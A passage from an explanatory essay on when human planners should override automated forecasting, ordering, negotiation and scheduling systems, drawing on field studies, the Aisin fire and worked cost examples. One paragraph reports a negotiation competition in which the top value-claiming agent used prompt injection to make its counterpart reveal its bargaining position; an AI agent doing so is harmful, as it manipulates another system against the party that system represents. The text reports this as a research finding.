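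A supplier's habits can also be missing from the data for years. The system lists the contract's delivery time of one week. The buyer knows that delivery takes closer to two weeks in August, when half the supplier's staff are on holiday, and orders early. The order record shows the earlier date but not the reason.

Planners learn some information in confidence, and a salesperson may be unwilling to type a customer's troubles into a shared system. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) half-jokingly lists happy hour as a place where buyers pick up valuable information.

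Whether a fact is private depends on the model as well as the planner. Once a firm connects its forecasting system to a weather service, a hot weekend is no longer private information. Suppose the model has already raised Saturday's mean demand from 100 to 130 for the heat, and a planner who doesn't know this adds another 30. The planner is right about the heat, but counting it twice raises the order from 147 to 177 and the expected cost from about 28 to about 47.

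### What people do to forecasts

Changes to forecasts are easier to study than changes to orders, because firms often store the system's forecast, the planner's version and the eventual sales. The best-known study is *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009). An earlier working paper on the research, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), covers about 66,000 forecasts from three manufacturers (of drugs, food and household products) and a retailer, mostly from 2004 and 2005. The systems used simple methods that extend each product's past sales. Staff from forecasting, marketing, sales and production then met to review these forecasts and agree on changes.

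Reviewing and adjusting forecasts took a lot of work. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took up about 80 hours of managers' time, according to *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, by Fildes and Goodwin. The food manufacturer changed more than nine in ten of its forecasts. The retailer changed only about 8 per cent, but its four forecasters had to handle over 26,000 forecasts each week.

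In the table below, a change is in the right direction if people raised the system's forecast and actual sales were above it, or lowered the forecast and sales were below it. A "small" change is smaller, in percentage terms, than the median change for that organisation and direction. The last two columns give the average error as a percentage of actual sales.

| Forecasts changed | Small changes in the right direction | Large changes in the right direction | Error before | Error after |
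|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% | 29% | 40% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% | 47% | 27% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% | 32% | 65% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% | 41% | 29% |

Large changes to forecasts were more often in the right direction than small ones. Fildes and colleagues treat size as a rough sign of how reliable the planner thought the information was, since people who are unsure tend to make smaller changes. Small changes may often be based on no information at all. In laboratory experiments they review, forecasters saw patterns in random variation and adjusted for them. In one experiment, people kept making changes even though the screen showed that these were costing them money.

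Downward changes helped and upward ones mostly did harm, though less uniformly than the averages suggest. At the manufacturers, the median error after an upward change fell slightly, from 20 to 18 per cent, so a minority of very large increases must have caused much of the harm. At the retailer, by contrast, increases made the typical forecast worse. For the products it selected, that forecast was about right before the increase and 39 per cent above sales afterwards.

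A change in the right direction can still make things worse if it goes too far. In the factory example, if only half the canteen's trade disappears, mean demand falls to 80. A planner who expected 60 and ordered 77 then faces an expected cost of about 45, compared with about 38 if the order had stayed at 117. Fildes and colleagues found that changes that went the right way but not far enough consistently improved accuracy, while upward changes that overshot often reduced it.

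The retailer's system forecasts were also poor. Repeating the latest sales figure was more accurate on average than either the system's forecasts or the planners' versions. So part of this evidence comes from people trying to correct a weak model, and they may do better or worse with a strong one.

*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examines a machine-learning system at a large European grocery retailer. The data cover 30 million forecasts from 2019, each for one product in one store on one day. Planners changed about 5 per cent of them, or some 1.5 million, and half of the changes improved the forecast, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university of two of the researchers. On average, the planners' changes did not improve accuracy.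 Large increases were common and often inaccurate, while large cuts were rarer and more accurate.

Khosrowabadi says in the summary that planners tended to overcompensate for weather and discounts, which the system had already taken into account. Her co-author Hoberg adds that knowledge of things the system doesn't account for, such as a local event or a competitor's action, can raise the chance of a better forecast to more than 70 per cent. If so, whether a planner's change is worth accepting may depend on what prompted it.

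The largest recent reanalysis gives less reason to expect that such knowledge often reaches the forecast. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Forecasters' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Downward changes usually helped, particularly large ones, while upward changes were again more likely to do harm. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information unavailable to the algorithm, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant or less useful cues instead.

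### What people do to orders

An order changes the data that people later use to judge it. If the planner cuts the order to 77 and the shop sells out, recorded sales will be 77 and the tip will look exactly right, even if real demand was higher. A firm that estimates the lost sales must still work out what the larger order would have earned. The strongest evidence therefore comes from experiments in which a firm lets people intervene on some products but not others.

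Observational studies can still show what planners are trying to do. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar et al., 2010) examines five stores of a supermarket chain whose managers could change the system's orders. The managers regularly moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones, mainly to account for the cost of unpacking deliveries and filling shelves, which the system ignored. Scoring the managers on forecast accuracy would have missed this purpose. Once the researchers understood the pattern, they could build it into the ordering rule, which then spread the work more evenly than the managers had.

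Changes in timing are not always so sensible. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field experiment described in a 2022 talk abstract, found that store managers postponed orders when the system recommended one and rushed to order when it did not. The abstract attributes such departures to behavioural biases. The order record alone may not show whether a manager is saving labour or is just uncomfortable with the system.

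Planners' own incentives also affect how they change recommendations. *Human-machine interaction in order decisions* examines about 180,000 orders at a maker of material-handling equipment. Planners were more likely to change a recommendation when the part was important for production, the supply uncertain and the delivery time long. They changed orders in the direction that suited their own targets, such as cutting them to reduce the value of stock. They also cut orders when supply was very uncertain, although a cautious buyer would be expected to order more. The study doesn't measure whether these changes improved results.

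Two experiments in car parts and spare parts retailing measured profit and reached opposite results. The first, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), tested what happened when a car parts retailer let its merchants override a data-driven decision tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall. They increased it for products in their growth stage but reduced it for mature and declining products, which have long histories for a model to learn from.

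The second experiment let merchants change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, which then calculated stock levels. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) found in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* that profitability was 4.92 per cent higher than under full automation. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, and the automated and reviewed products were similar in margin, stock and supplier size.

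Most of the gain came from the products that had earned the highest gross margin in the previous year. In Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix, the top tenth by this measure accounts for about two-thirds of the total benefit, and the top fifth for 97 per cent. The merchants' changes reduced profit on products in the second-lowest fifth. They spread their effort almost evenly, changing the forecasts of 82 per cent of the high-margin half of established products and 79 per cent of the low-margin half.

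Growth products again benefited most from human review. Their average squared forecast error fell by about 60 per cent, while the error for established products barely changed. The size of that fall is uncertain because there were only 521 growth products, about 3 per cent of the total, but the error for growth products fell in both experiments.

### Why the results differ

The 2025 appendix includes a simple way to think about all these studies. Let e be the error in the system's forecast (forecast minus demand), and let a be the planner's change. The error in the final forecast is e + a, and its variance is

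var(e + a) = var(e) + var(a) + 2 cov(e, a)

The second term is the variation that the planner's changes add. The third term reflects the planner's information. If the planner tends to cut forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, the covariance is negative, but the total falls only if the covariance is larger in size than half of var(a). A planner with real information can still make forecasts worse, because the changes also contain guesswork.

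The merchants in the second experiment passed this test. Their changes added a variance of 2,361, and the covariance was −2,065, so the variance of the error fell by about 1,770 (2 × 2,065 − 2,361). On average, about 0.87 of each unit of change corrected a real error, whereas 0.5 would have left the variance unchanged.

Now suppose a planner has no private information and reacts to last week's sales, moving the next order by half the difference whenever demand was above or below 100. If the weeks are independent and the mean is still 100, the covariance is zero. The variance of the error rises from 400 to 500, and the expected cost rises from 28 to about 31 a week. The loss is small for one product, but a firm with thousands of products pays it on every one, in addition to the planner's salary.

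Some evidence suggests that better technology can encourage this sort of reaction. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, report two laboratory experiments and a field study with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was moving to an AI-based system. Managers made larger corrections after poor forecasts from AI than after equally poor ones from a traditional model. They also made smaller changes as a system improved, so they were responding to its performance. But the system's past errors are usually in the data already, so the firm could automate any correction based on them alone.

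The planner's advantage also depends on how far ahead the forecast is made. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a retail field experiment in which people helped most with long horizons and low uncertainty, and least with short horizons and high uncertainty. The result for uncertainty may be surprising, since uncertainty is the usual argument for keeping a person involved. One plausible reason for the overall pattern is that a planner may know about next season's contract long before it affects sales, while much of what determines tomorrow's sales is already in this week's data. And when sales vary widely from day to day, it is hard for anyone to tell a real change from chance. The four-company study likewise found that adjustments helped more for products with steadier sales.

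None of this fully explains why one experiment with merchants found a loss and the other a gain. The results may differ because of what the merchants were allowed to change. Suppose a merchant correctly learns that mean demand will be 60. If the merchant enters 60 as the forecast, the algorithm adds a margin against shortages and orders 77, at an expected cost of 28. If the merchant enters 60 as the order, the margin is left out and the expected cost is about 40. To avoid that, the merchant would have to calculate the margin, which is normally the algorithm's job. This explanation is still a reasonable guess, because the two experiments also used different tools and nobody has compared the two kinds of override in the same firm.

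The margin can also end up too large. A planner who fears empty shelves might raise the forecast from 100 to 117. The ordering rule then adds its own 17, the shop orders 134, and the expected cost rises to about 36. This may explain some of the optimism in the forecasting studies. Fildes and colleagues note that unequal costs of overstocking and understocking can bias forecasts, and cite an earlier study of a multinational in which 92 per cent of forecasters thought company politics influenced their numbers.

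### What a tip is worth

If the tip about the factory is right and mean demand falls to 60, the planner's best order is 60 + 0.84 × 20, or about 77. The usual order of 117 would leave the shop with much unsold stock, at an expected cost of about 57. Ordering 77 reduces the expected cost to 28, so acting on a correct tip saves about 29.

If the tip is wrong and the mean is still 100, the order of 77 will usually fall short, and each missing unit costs 4. The expected cost is about 99 instead of 28, a loss of about 71. Let q be the chance that the tip is right. Switching from 117 to 77 pays only if

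29 × q > 71 × (1 − q)

which requires q to be above about 71 per cent. This is much stricter than the test for the competitor's closure, where the planner needed only about a one-in-three chance of a real increase before ordering more. The difference comes from the costs. If a leftover unit cost as much as a missing one, the threshold for the factory tip would be 50 per cent.

Planners can easily overestimate how often they meet such a threshold. Suppose a planner hears 20 rumours of this size in a year and acts on all of them, and 8 turn out to be true. The 8 successes save about 230 and are easy to retell. The 12 mistakes cost about 850, and some are hard to see in the sales records.

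The share of changes in the right direction also overstates how reliable planners' tips are. Demand falls below 100 in about 98 per cent of weeks when the tip is true, but it also does so by chance in half of weeks when the tip is false. In this example, a planner whose cuts are in the right direction 80 per cent of the time, about the rate for large cuts in the four-company study, would therefore have tips that are right only about 63 per cent of the time. That is too low for ordering 77 to be better than ordering 117.

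But the planner does not have to choose between those two numbers. With a doubtful tip, demand next week follows a mixture of the two bell curves, and the shop should still aim for an 80 per cent chance of meeting it. The best order Q satisfies

q × P(demand ≤ Q if the mean is 60) + (1 − q) × P(demand ≤ Q if the mean is 100) = 0.8

An order of 96 would meet demand 96 per cent of the time if the factory closes and 42 per cent of the time if it doesn't. When q, the probability of closure, is 0.7, the overall chance of meeting demand is 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.42, or about 0.8. The next table gives the result for other values of q.

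| Chance that the tip is right | Best order | Its expected cost | Expected cost of ordering 117 | Expected cost of ordering 77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 106 | 40 | 42 | 63 |
| 70% | 96 | 40 | 48 | 49 |
| 90% | 82 | 34 | 54 | 35 |

An intermediate order helps most when ignoring the tip and fully believing it look about equally good to the planner. At 70 per cent, it saves about 8 compared with either. At 50 per cent, a full override would be a bad mistake, but cutting the order by 11 units is still worthwhile. The best order is also higher than the simple weighted average of 77 and 117, which would be 89 at 70 per cent, because running short costs more than having stock left. People are unlikely to get this weighting right by feel, and there are better ways to obtain a planner's estimate and combine it with the forecast.

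The planner could also ring the factory. If the call established whether the canteen had gone, the shop would order either 77 or 117, and its expected cost would be 28. Without the call, its lowest expected cost at 50 or 70 per cent is about 40. So the call is worth up to 12 for this week's order alone, and more if the shop would otherwise need several weeks of sales to find out.

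## Relationships with suppliers and customers

The canteen manager had no duty to warn the planner that the factory was closing. People in business often do such favours. A supplier fits in a rush order, a buyer accepts a late delivery without claiming the penalty, and each expects the other to return the favour. These favours matter to operations because they affect what a firm can get when something goes wrong.

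### Promises that no court enforces

*Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines a relational contract as an informal agreement sustained by the value of the future relationship. A court can enforce a formal contract only if the parties specified its terms in advance and can later prove what happened. A supplier's promise that "we'll look after you if supplies run short" meets neither condition, although the two firms can usually tell whether the supplier kept it. Such an agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side expects to lose more by breaking it than it would gain.

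Suppose the shop's supplier has always filled the shop's orders first when goods are scarce. A new purchasing manager claims a rebate of 500 that the contract allows but nobody has claimed before. The supplier pays, then takes the shop off its priority list. Shortages occur in one year out of four and last six weeks. During a shortage, priority customers still get their full orders, but the shop now gets only 50 units a week. It misses about 50 sales a week at 4 each, so its weekly cost is 200 instead of the usual 28. The extra cost over six weeks is about 1,030, which averages 258 a year.

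To compare this with the 500, the shop needs the present value of all the future losses. If the interest rate is r and there is a chance d each year that the relationship would have ended anyway, a yearly loss of L starting next year has a present value of

L × (1 − d)/(r + d)

With r at 10 per cent and no chance that the relationship ends early, the loss is 2,580, about five times the rebate. With a 30 per cent chance each year that it ends, the loss is about 450, which is less than the rebate, so claiming the rebate pays. The break-even chance is about 27 per cent. A firm that expects to change suppliers soon therefore has a reason to claim the rebate from its current supplier, and the supplier can work this out too.

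The supplier makes a similar calculation. In a shortage, it could sell the 67 units a week that it reserves for the shop (117 − 50) to other customers. If they would pay 1 more per unit, it gives up about 400 by keeping its promise to the shop. Even if it doesn't resent the rebate, it will keep that promise only while it expects the shop's future business to be worth more than that.

The shop is itself a supplier to the canteen. If only 50 units arrive and passing customers pay slightly more than the canteen, a rule that maximises this week's profit serves the passing customers first. If the canteen then moves its weekly order of 40 units to another shop, the first shop loses about 160 a week from then on.

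Gibbons and Henderson (2016) argue that relational contracts have to solve problems of both credibility and clarity. The shop may believe the supplier's promise and still misunderstand it. If the shop thinks "priority" means full orders, and the supplier means that the shop is served first from whatever remains after the hospitals' orders, only the shop will think the promise was broken in the next shortage. Baker and colleagues see a role for managers in formulating, communicating and changing such agreements.

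### What purchase records leave out

Purchase records usually have one row per order, with a price, a quantity and a delivery date. If a firm claims a rebate of 500 from a supplier, the records show a gain of 500. If the supplier misses deliveries as a result, perhaps two years later, the records give the reason as "supplier shortage" and nothing connects them to the rebate. A system that chooses the best action for each transaction will claim every rebate and late-delivery penalty that the contract allows. Baker and colleagues credit the economist Benjamin Klein with the observation that a firm can break an informal agreement by enforcing the formal one. An automated system could break informal agreements this way every day without anyone having decided to.

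A model could learn the long-run cost of squeezing suppliers, but it would need years of records on each one. Suppose a firm has 40 suppliers and squeezes half of them, and each supplier has a one-in-four chance of a shortage in any year. Each group would then have only about five shortages a year, too few to learn much from. Buyers also tend to squeeze the suppliers they can most easily do without, so past data would make squeezing look safer than it is. In practice, somebody who knows the supplier has to estimate what priority is worth, and the firm can enter that figure as a cost in the system.

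### The Aisin fire

On Saturday 1 February 1997, fire broke out at a factory of the parts maker Aisin Seiki in Kariya, Japan. Aisin was Toyota's only source of proportioning valves, small brake parts that help prevent skidding. The factory made 32,500 valves a day for Toyota and other carmakers, and Toyota had two or three days' stock. Replacing the special machines could take months. By Tuesday, almost all of Toyota's assembly plants had stopped.

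Nishiguchi and Beaudet's *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (1997) reconstructed the recovery from interviews at six of the companies involved. Aisin set up an emergency team while the valve lines were still burning and began faxing drawings to possible helpers the next day. Sixty-two firms started preparing to make valves, most of them for the first time. One helper, Brother, made sewing machines and had never produced a car part. About 150 other firms helped indirectly, including machine-tool makers that took exhibition models out of their showrooms. Koritsu Sangyo, an Aisin supplier with 320 employees, had a prototype ready on Monday. The Japan Times' *Toyota plants back in operation* (1997) reported that all of Toyota's assembly lines were running again on Friday 7 February.

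Firms such as Denso, Toyota's largest supplier, began work without an agreement on payment. Aisin later reimbursed their direct costs, which came to more than 300 million yen at Denso alone. Toyota also paid its first-tier suppliers 1 per cent of their January to March sales to Toyota, over 15 billion yen in total. Most of them announced that they would pass much of this on to their own suppliers.

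The firms did the work first and trusted that fair payment would follow, as relational contract theory would predict, but this is weak evidence of personal loyalty. Nishiguchi and Beaudet write that the volunteers were in many ways forced to help, since refusing could have lost them future business and most suppliers were losing millions of yen each day Toyota stayed shut. Toyota also owned about 20 per cent of Aisin and 58 per cent of Taiho Kogyo, another helper. Many other firms declined because they judged their equipment or skills inadequate, so goodwill alone would not have been enough.

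The best evidence that personal ties helped comes from Koritsu Sangyo, a supplier to Aisin. Suppliers like Koritsu sent junior executives to Aisin for long periods of training. After years of working with Aisin, Koritsu could start without detailed explanations, while other firms struggled to decode the drawings. However, Koritsu also depended heavily on Aisin's orders, so it had more reason than most to hurry. Because the evidence comes from one fire, with no comparison group and interviews only at firms that took part, nobody can separate the effect of friendship from those of money, ownership and skill. Toyota's close relationship with Aisin also contributed to the danger. Toyota had been moving towards several sources for each part, but it relied on Aisin alone for this one because Aisin's record was so good.

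Software could do some of that week's work today. Aisin added 250 landlines and 300 mobile phones and still couldn't answer all the calls. A system that sent out drawings and logged offers of machinery would have left its engineers more time to solve production problems.

### How partners respond to software

Suppliers may treat an automated buyer differently even when it asks for the same thing as a person. In *AI and Procurement*, a field experiment that Cui, Li and Zhang published in 2022, a trading company requested wholesale prices through male buyers, female buyers and a chatbot. According to Emory Business, the products were car accessories on the Chinese platform 1688, and the team analysed just under 4,000 quotes from about as many suppliers. The chatbot received higher quotes than the human buyers did. When the buyer signalled that a smart algorithm would help choose the supplier,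 the quotes to the chatbot fell.

Suppliers may have assumed that a bare chatbot would not compare offers. If so, they were responding to its apparent weakness in bargaining, which a firm can correct without hiring anyone. The experiment collected about one quote per supplier, so it shows how sellers treat a new enquiry, but not how a supplier of ten years would react if a chatbot replaced the buyer it knew.

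*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment on repeated dealings, in which 2,234 people in groups of three played ten rounds of dividing 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen described each opponent as "Human" or "AI", although every player was human. In mixed groups, players labelled "AI" earned about 18 per cent less per round (£0.725 against £0.879). Opponents left them out of agreements somewhat more often, but about 71 per cent of the gap came from smaller shares in the deals that included them.

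The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners. Describing the AI as acting for a human did not help much either. The gap was £0.160 when the label meant an independent agent and £0.148 when it meant a delegate, a difference that could easily be chance. The players were Americans in an online game with small stakes, with no shared history and no business to lose. The result is a reason to expect some penalty in trade, but not a reliable estimate of its size.

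The 18 per cent also applies to a share of the gains from a deal, and that share is usually much smaller than the price. Suppose a supplier would accept 90 for something that the buyer values at 110. At a price of 100, each side gains 10. A buyer who gains 18 per cent less pays 101.8. On a $10,000 contract, this penalty is $180, which is probably less than a day of a human negotiator's time costs. On a $10 million contract it is $180,000, and a human negotiator would be cheap by comparison.

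### Negotiations at Walmart and between agents

Large companies have mostly begun by automating negotiations with their smaller suppliers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* (2023) explains that procurement teams normally negotiate only with the suppliers that account for 80 per cent of spending, about a fifth of the total. The rest get standard terms. Walmart used a chatbot to negotiate with some of these small suppliers. Within limits set beforehand by staff, it could offer earlier payment or better termination terms in exchange for a lower price. Average savings were between 7 and 10 per cent. In follow-up surveys, 67 per cent of suppliers said the system was easy to use, and 83 per cent liked being able to make a counteroffer.

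For many of these suppliers, the chatbot was their first chance to negotiate with Walmart, so it did not replace a human relationship. That may explain much of the good reception. However, the figures come from the company, and price savings would not show whether a supplier later served Walmart last in a shortage. Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Pactum's AI Contract Negotiations*, a teaching case on the pilots at Walmart and the shipping company Maersk, mentions both savings and difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships.

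Another common argument for keeping people in these roles is that software cannot be warm. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar claim in a competition run from MIT. The 253 entrants wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations with one another over a chair's price, a lease and a job offer. Another model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and pursuit of one's own interest).

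Warm agents reached agreement more often, and their counterparts rated the experience more highly, but the agents took less from each deal. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one issue against another, the extra deals more than made up for this. As a hypothetical example, a warm agent that closed 80 of 100 negotiations at 50 points each would earn 4,000 points, while a cold one that closed 60 at 60 points each would earn 3,600. Dominant agents took more from each deal but created less joint value, and they were no more likely to reach agreement.

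The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, embedding commands in its messages that made the other agent disclose its bargaining position. It ranked in the bottom 4 per cent for how its counterparts felt about the negotiation. Each negotiation was a single encounter, so the competition did not test how prompt injection would affect later dealings. The agent with the best combined results prepared at length before negotiating. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time and ranked near the top for value claimed and for its counterparts' satisfaction.

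Software can produce friendly language, and friendly language helps even when another machine is reading it, but it is less clear whether this builds a relationship. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) reports mixed evidence on whether people respond to an AI's warmth as they would to a person's. It also leaves open whether warmth helps more as trust accumulates and whether the early gains from dominance fade as counterparts become resentful. For a relational contract, these questions matter most. A supplier that reserves scarce stock for the shop needs to believe that the shop will still value the favour next year, and a friendly message is weak evidence of that.

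### Which contacts need a named person

Firms can most safely automate exchanges in which the written terms cover everything that matters to both sides. Price requests, delivery date confirmations and renewals of small contracts usually qualify. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart lets AI settle replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval, while Maersk has a person approve the final agreement.

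A named person is worth the expense when somebody makes, changes or calls in an unwritten promise. This includes asking a supplier for priority, deciding which customers won't get their full orders, and explaining why the firm has let a partner down. Grupo Herdez, a Mexican food manufacturer, wanted software to run online auctions for its purchasing, but it had bought from some of its suppliers for 40 years or more. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, its procurement managers first had to meet the suppliers' senior leaders and explain why the company needed them to compete for its business.

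The person needs enough authority to keep a promise. In TechTarget, David Vallejo of the software company SAP says that businesses still want people involved when decisions affect several companies and customer commitments, but mainly to approve the decisions. An approver who never meets the supplier can stop a bad offer but can't agree with the supplier on what "priority" means. If the buyer answers every request with "I'll see what the system allows", the supplier has little reason to do more than is required.

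If one person handles a relationship, unwritten promises can be lost when that person leaves. A short record of favours asked and given makes a handover possible. The purchasing system should also have access to this record, or the system may claim a penalty that the buyer waived over the phone.

It seems better for a firm to tell suppliers that their contact is automated than to give its chatbot a human name to avoid the penalty for an AI label. Whether or not the law requires disclosure, a supplier that discovers the deception has reason to doubt the firm's other unwritten promises. Revilla and Saenz recommend setting out the parties' obligations to disclose their use of AI. It would also help to give the supplier the name and number of someone who can make an exception, for cases the written terms don't cover. These steps may not remove the penalty, since describing the AI as a human's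 delegate made little difference in the bargaining game.

### Signs that a relationship is wearing thin

Deliveries may stay on time long after a supplier has stopped making any special effort. The earlier signs appear in things the contract doesn't cover. A supplier that used to call about a likely delay now lets the shop find out on the day. It starts charging for small changes that used to be free, or answers a request by quoting a clause. Customers show similar signs when they stop mentioning their plans and start asking for competing quotes.

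A firm can track some of this by logging requests that go beyond the contract. If a supplier agreed to 16 of 20 rush orders last year and 9 of 20 this year, the drop is larger than chance would usually produce. The supplier could be short of capacity for everyone, so the buyer should try to find out whether other customers are also being refused. A log with no requests is harder to interpret. Once a system places every order on standard terms, nobody asks for favours, and the firm may not learn that it has lost priority until the next shortage.

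Other signs are a new owner, a contract close to its end, and a buyer openly testing replacements. Each raises d, the chance that the relationship will end, and so lowers what either side would lose by breaking a promise. These signs follow from the theory, and a firm would have to check its own records to see which of them give useful warning.

Some weak supplier relationships are not worth repairing. If a second supplier could provide the missing 67 units a week during a shortage for 1 more per unit, losing priority with the first would cost about 400 per shortage, or 100 a year instead of 258. Having a buyer spend an afternoon every month protecting that priority would then probably cost the shop more than the priority saved.

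## Finding options the model does not contain

No planning system would have listed a maker of sewing machines among Toyota's possible suppliers of brake valves. An optimiser picks the best action among those that somebody has encoded. In symbols, it solves

maximise f(a) over all a in A

where A is the set of actions that the constraints allow and f scores each one. A person can add an action to A, relax a constraint that keeps an action out of it, or replace f with a different goal. Creativity in operations means making one of these three changes, and it often takes no more imagination than a phone call.

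The shop's ordering rule covers every possible quantity, but under the current supplier terms none has an expected cost below 28 a week. Suppose the planner persuades the supplier to take back unsold units on terms that halve the shop's loss on each, from 1 to 0.5. The critical fractile rises to 4/4.5, or about 0.89, the best order rises to 124, and the expected cost falls to about 17 a week.

Adding actions to the set cannot make the best one worse, provided that f scores the new actions correctly. The scores for new actions are usually the least reliable, because the firm has no record of their results. For example, the supplier may accept returns and then stop filling rush orders.

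### A roster with no solution

The café beside the concert hall needs two people on Friday and two on Saturday evening. It has four workers, and nobody may work both evenings. Ana and Carla are listed as unavailable on Saturdays, while Ben and Dev can work either day. The only valid roster has Ana and Carla on Friday and Ben and Dev on Saturday. Then Ben asks for Saturday off to go to a wedding. Dev is now the only person available that evening, so the problem is infeasible, meaning that no roster satisfies every rule.

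The manager knows that Carla stays home on Saturdays to look after her son, and that his grandmother is visiting this weekend. The manager asks Carla to swap with Ben. Carla agrees on the condition that the café pays 30 for her taxi home. Changing one entry in the availability table gives a valid roster, with Ana and Ben on Friday and Carla and Dev on Saturday.

Some schedulers never report that a problem is infeasible. *A Mixed-Integer Linear Program to create the shifts in a supermarket* (2024) treats staffing demand as a soft constraint, which the program can break for a penalty, so that it can always produce a schedule. A café scheduler built this way would put Dev alone on Saturday. If that loses 200 in profit and an agency worker would cost an extra 140, the swap at 30 is easily the best choice, but a manager who sees a finished roster has no particular reason to look for it. Even if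 Carla had only a one-in-five chance of agreeing, asking her before booking the agency would take a few minutes and save an expected 0.2 × (140 − 30), or 22.

### Which constraints can move

The supermarket model records availability as 1 or 0 for each employee and time slot. A 0 could mean a hospital appointment, a weekly football match or a preference the employee entered on their first day. The manager can ask an employee to miss the football match but cannot negotiate the legal limit on working hours. The program cannot distinguish fixed constraints from negotiable ones unless somebody has labelled them.

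*Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation* (2026) labels the constraints on a municipal water utility's roster as hard, meaning every roster must satisfy them, or soft, according to what the department considers mandatory or desirable. Having one manager on duty is mandatory, while having two is a target. Some fairness rules are also hard, such as the rule that the number of holidays and office-closed days people have off can differ by at most one across regular and contract staff. Users cannot switch a constraint from one type to the other on screen, because a newly mandatory rule might conflict with the rest.

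Software can also choose which constraints to relax. In *A study on constraint extraction and exception exclusion in care worker scheduling* (2025), the program generally treats constraints as hard at first. If it can't find a schedule, it softens them one after another, starting with the longest, until it finds one. This is a reasonable way to get a schedule, but the length of a constraint doesn't show how much breaking it would bother a care worker. Human schedulers also broke soft constraints, and managers' schedules often failed to meet all staff requests.

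A negotiable constraint usually protects somebody, so relaxing it can hurt that person even when it doesn't affect the manager's budget. If Carla always says yes, the manager will probably keep asking her, and a worker who depends on the manager for hours may not feel free to refuse. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Optimizing work schedules* reports lower job satisfaction and more difficulty finding childcare among workers who had a week's notice or less. A manager could track who has accepted changes and offer Carla first choice of a later weekend in return.

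### Changing schedules in shops

Retail provides the most relevant data on what managers do with automated schedules. Kwon's dissertation, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024), includes a chapter written with Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo on how store managers can raise labour productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, which summarises this line of research, reports that managers changed schedules frequently and that their changes were associated with higher labour productivity. They drew on private information about local conditions and what individual employees, particularly new ones, could do. Many of the final schedules broke the availability constraints recorded in the system, which suggests that managers treated these as negotiable.

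Indeavor's page *AI Powered Analytics* cites a Harvard write-up of a study in which managers overrode the schedule for 84 per cent of 99 million shifts. The figure doesn't distinguish a start time moved by 15 minutes from a shift given to someone else. Indeavor, which sells scheduling software and a way to clean up workforce data, blames inaccurate inputs. These are probably part of the explanation, but they need a different remedy from negotiable constraints. If Carla's unavailability dates from an evening course that ended in June, the firm should correct the record once, but if she can work some Saturdays when her son's grandmother visits, somebody has to ask her each time.

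The association between overrides and productivity does not prove that the overrides raised productivity. Good managers may both change more schedules and run better shops for other reasons. An unexpectedly busy week can also raise sales per hour and prompt the manager to rearrange shifts, so overrides and productivity would rise together even if the overrides achieved nothing. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as a store's size, but a manager's skill is much harder to measure. An experiment like the two with retail merchants would give firmer evidence.

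Labour productivity can also rise while profit falls. Suppose a store schedules 100 hours of labour and has sales of 10,000, or 100 per hour. The manager cuts the schedule to 90 hours, and sales fall to 9,500. Sales per hour rise to about 106. If the store keeps 40 per cent of sales before wages and pays 15 an hour, it saves 150 in wages but loses 200 in margin.

UNC Kenan-Flagler reports that gross profit at Belk, an American department store chain, rose by 2 per cent within a few months after people began overriding its automated schedules about half the time. This compares profit before and after the change, and the season, prices or range of goods could also have changed in those months. Gains like these may also lead to problems for staff later. Kwon argues in another chapter of the dissertation that inconsistent schedules can increase lateness and absence, even though they may help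 a store match its staff to demand.

Managers also override for less useful reasons. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, relaying a Business Insider report, describes warehouse managers who repeatedly overrode a new AI labour-management system, especially when it seemed to leave their own area short of staff. A manager who gets extra staff this way may be correcting the system's information about a busy warehouse, or may be protecting one team's results while hurting another's.

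### Showing planners where a plan can give

Software can make useful changes to a plan easier to find. *Getting to the Obvious Answer the Hard Way* (DeJans, 2026), an article in the INFORMS Journal on Applied Analytics, describes how a large manufacturer introduced such software. Dozens of planners had kept their own spreadsheets, which a coordinator reconciled by hand. One planner spent 45 minutes honouring a supplier's minimum order that had expired two quarters earlier.

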